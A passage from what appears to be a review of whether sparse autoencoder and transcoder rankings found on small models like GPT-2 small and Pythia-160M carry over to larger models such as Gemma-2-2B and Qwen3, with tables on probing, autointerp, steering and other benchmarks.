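| GPT-2 small | Bloom's ReLU SAE at layer 7, OpenAI's TopK SAE at layer 8 |
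| Gemma-2-2B | TopK from SAEBench, JumpReLU from Gemma Scope, a Matryoshka SAE with 32k latents |

TopK is the only alternative tested on both models, so the new SAEs and TopK are the only pair of methods that the two studies share. The Matryoshka SAE was the strongest alternative on sae-probes at an L0 of 40, where it roughly matched the new SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma and beat them at layer 20. No one could have predicted this loss from the GPT-2 results, because the GPT-2 baselines did not include a Matryoshka SAE. Noroozi and colleagues trained their SAEs on about 29 million tokens, compared with 300 million for Bloom's, so unequal training is unlikely to explain the win on GPT-2.

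The method from Naihin and Stambler addresses a bias toward long activation vectors. An ordinary encoder multiplies how well an activation aligns with a latent's direction by the activation's length. An activation of length 10 with a cosine similarity of 0.3 gets a score of 3, while one of length 2 with a similarity of 0.9 gets only 1.8. The better match loses, although many language models rescale activations to a standard length before using them. Their encoder instead learns how much the length should count:

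$$s_i(x)=e^{b}\,\lVert x_c\rVert^{a}\cos(x_c,w_i)+b_i$$

Here $x_c$ is the activation minus the decoder bias, $w_i$ is the latent's encoder direction, and $a$, $b$ and $b_i$ are learned numbers. The value of $a$ sets how much the length counts, from not at all at $a=0$ to in full at $a=1$. On Qwen3-8B, a shared $a$ settled at about 0.26 at layer 18.

They compared this encoder with the ordinary one on three sizes of Qwen3, using three widths and three training seeds for each. These are the average gains in accuracy with one latent, in percentage points:

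| Language model | Activation size | 4 latents per dimension | 8 | 16 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,048 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,560 | 11.2 | 12.5 | 11.4 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 10.9 | 9.0 | 7.6 | 9.2 |

The new encoder wins in all nine settings, each time by more than twice the standard deviation between seeds. This is good evidence that the ranking holds from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters within one family. The encoder also wins on Gemma-2-2B, but by 3.4 points, compared with 6.1 on Qwen3-1.7B at the same relative width. Naihin and Stambler attribute the smaller gain to Gemma's small activation vectors, but these are slightly larger than Qwen3-1.7B's. Differences between the two families are at least as plausible a cause.

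Absolute scores vary widely between experiments, so it matters here that methods are compared within the same one. The paper reports one-latent scores of 0.530, 0.694 and 0.731 in different experiments for the ordinary BatchTopK SAE on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, trained on 50 million tokens with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 80. That spread is larger than any of the gains in the table, but the new encoder still scored 7 to 12 points higher than the ordinary SAE in each experiment.

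The lead may not extend to all models. Naihin and Stambler report that it disappears in the deep layers of Pythia-2.8B, Pythia-6.9B and Falcon-7B, but the figures they give come from a different test. They took directions from ordinary SAEs, removed each one from the model's activations, and checked whether cosine similarity or the ordinary score better predicted how much the removal would change the model's output. On Pythia-2.8B, cosine similarity did better for all directions at layer 8 but for only 40% at layer 24.

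The share of directions for which cosine similarity does better is a poor substitute for probing. At layer 9 of Qwen3-8B, that share was only about 44%, yet the new SAE scored 0.786 on one-latent probing, against 0.613 for an ordinary SAE trained on ten times as many tokens. A share below 50% on Pythia therefore doesn't show that the probing lead has disappeared there.

If the lead disappears, size can't be the whole reason, since Pythia-2.8B is larger than Qwen3-1.7B. The Pythia and Falcon models use LayerNorm, a rescaling step that subtracts the average of an activation's numbers before standardizing their spread. Qwen and Gemma use RMSNorm, which standardizes the activation's length without subtracting the average. Naihin and Stambler suggest that LayerNorm preserves some information about length, but they didn't test this. The explanation is incomplete at best, because doubling every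 number in an activation leaves the output of either step essentially unchanged.

GPT-2, like Pythia, uses LayerNorm, while Gemma, Llama and Qwen use RMSNorm. A method designed for RMSNorm could therefore look unpromising on GPT-2 and still work well on those models. The smallest model for which the paper reports a probing gain has about 14 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, so it is unknown how this encoder would rank on the smaller model.

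### Interpretability and steering

The most consistent autointerp result across models comes from comparing SAEs with transcoders, a related kind of dictionary. A transcoder learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input, whereas an SAE placed there reconstructs the output from the output itself. A skip transcoder adds a direct linear path from input to output, so its latents only have to account for what that path misses. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* compares the two kinds of dictionary on four language models, with 32 latents active per token. The first two score columns give fuzzing and detection scores as percentages, and the last gives the percentage increase in the language model's prediction loss.

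| Language model | Fuzzing, SAE → skip transcoder | Detection, SAE → skip transcoder | Added loss, SAE → skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 74.6 → 86.4 | 70.2 → 80.9 | 1.10 → 0.73 |
| Pythia-410M | 78.4 → 89.5 | 72.7 → 83.8 | 0.49 → 0.43 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 77.2 → 85.7 | 71.7 → 79.4 | 1.50 → 1.00 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80.5 → 84.6 | 75.8 → 79.6 | 1.60 → 0.53 |

The skip transcoder wins on every score and every model. The size of the gaps is stronger evidence than this consistency, because if each winner were random, the same method would still win on all four models one time in eight on any given score. The fuzzing gap shrinks from 11.8 points on Pythia-160M to 4.1 on Gemma-2-2B, so testing only the smaller model would have identified the better method but overestimated its advantage on the larger one.

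The gap may shrink for reasons other than model size. It barely changes between the two Pythia models, which share their training data, going from 11.8 points to 11.1. It drops more on Llama and Gemma, but the researchers also used different text to train and score the dictionaries for those models. The skip transcoder's advantage on prediction loss is largest on Gemma.

The skip connection affects the ranking. On Pythia-160M, the plain transcoder raised the loss by 1.23%, more than the SAE's 1.10%, though its latents were much easier to describe. Only the skip version was tested on the larger models, so we don't know whether the plain version would still raise the loss more than the SAE there. The other measures showed no clear winner, since sparse probing results were similar for both kinds of dictionary and the absorption results were noisy.

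A good set of data exists for comparing SAE architectures, but it doesn't include a small language model. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* covers five architectures (ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, Gated and JumpReLU) on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B, with six sparsity levels for each and a width of 16k throughout. Five architectures give ten pairs per sparsity level, which would be enough for a useful tau between models.

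The taus in that paper instead measure whether SAEs with better autointerp scores are also better for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations to push the model's output toward a concept. Over all 90 SAEs, tau is 0.30. It is 0.22 on Gemma-2-2B, 0.46 on Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.31 on Gemma-2-9B, so the relationship is positive on all three but doesn't grow steadily with model size.

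A ranking also needs matched sparsity, because part of the overall relationship comes from differences in L0. When the researchers compared only SAEs with similar L0 values, the average tau fell from 0.30 to 0.17. Tau was 0.54 at an L0 of about 50 and −0.22 at about 520, although the second figure is within the range that chance would produce for 15 SAEs.

On steering alone, BatchTopK stands out across the three models. The researchers selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token, and then steered with only those latents. BatchTopK had the largest and most stable improvement from this selection of the five architectures, though it may not have had the best final score on every model.

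### Results by measure

The table lists results for GPT-2 small separately from those that use Pythia-160M in its place. "Holds" means the reported winner or order is the same on the larger model.

| Measure | Methods | Small model | Larger model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | BatchTopK and TopK | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Holds |
| Reconstruction | Seven SAEBench methods | Pythia-160M as stand-in | Gemma-2-2B | Holds for the general trends; no published tau |
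| Autointerp | Skip transcoder and SAE | Pythia-160M as stand-in | Gemma-2-2B | Holds, with a smaller gap |
| Autointerp | SAE architectures | – | – | Untested |
| Sparse probing | AbsTopK, JumpReLU, TopK | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Holds |
| Sparse probing | AbsTopK, JumpReLU, TopK | GPT-2 small | Qwen3-4B | Fails, by small margins |
| Sparse probing | Matched filter SAE and TopK | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Holds |
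| sae-probes | Matched filter SAE and TopK | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Too close to call on either model |
| Absorption | AbsTopK, JumpReLU, TopK | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Fails at one Gemma layer, holds at the other |
| SCR | AbsTopK, JumpReLU, TopK | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-4B | Holds |
| SCR | Matryoshka and the other six | Pythia-160M as stand-in | Gemma-2-2B | Fails |
| TPP | AbsTopK, JumpReLU, TopK | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-4B | Holds for first place |
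| RAVEL | All | – | – | Untested with reliable GPT-2 scores |
| Unlearning | All | – | – | Untested with reliable GPT-2 scores |
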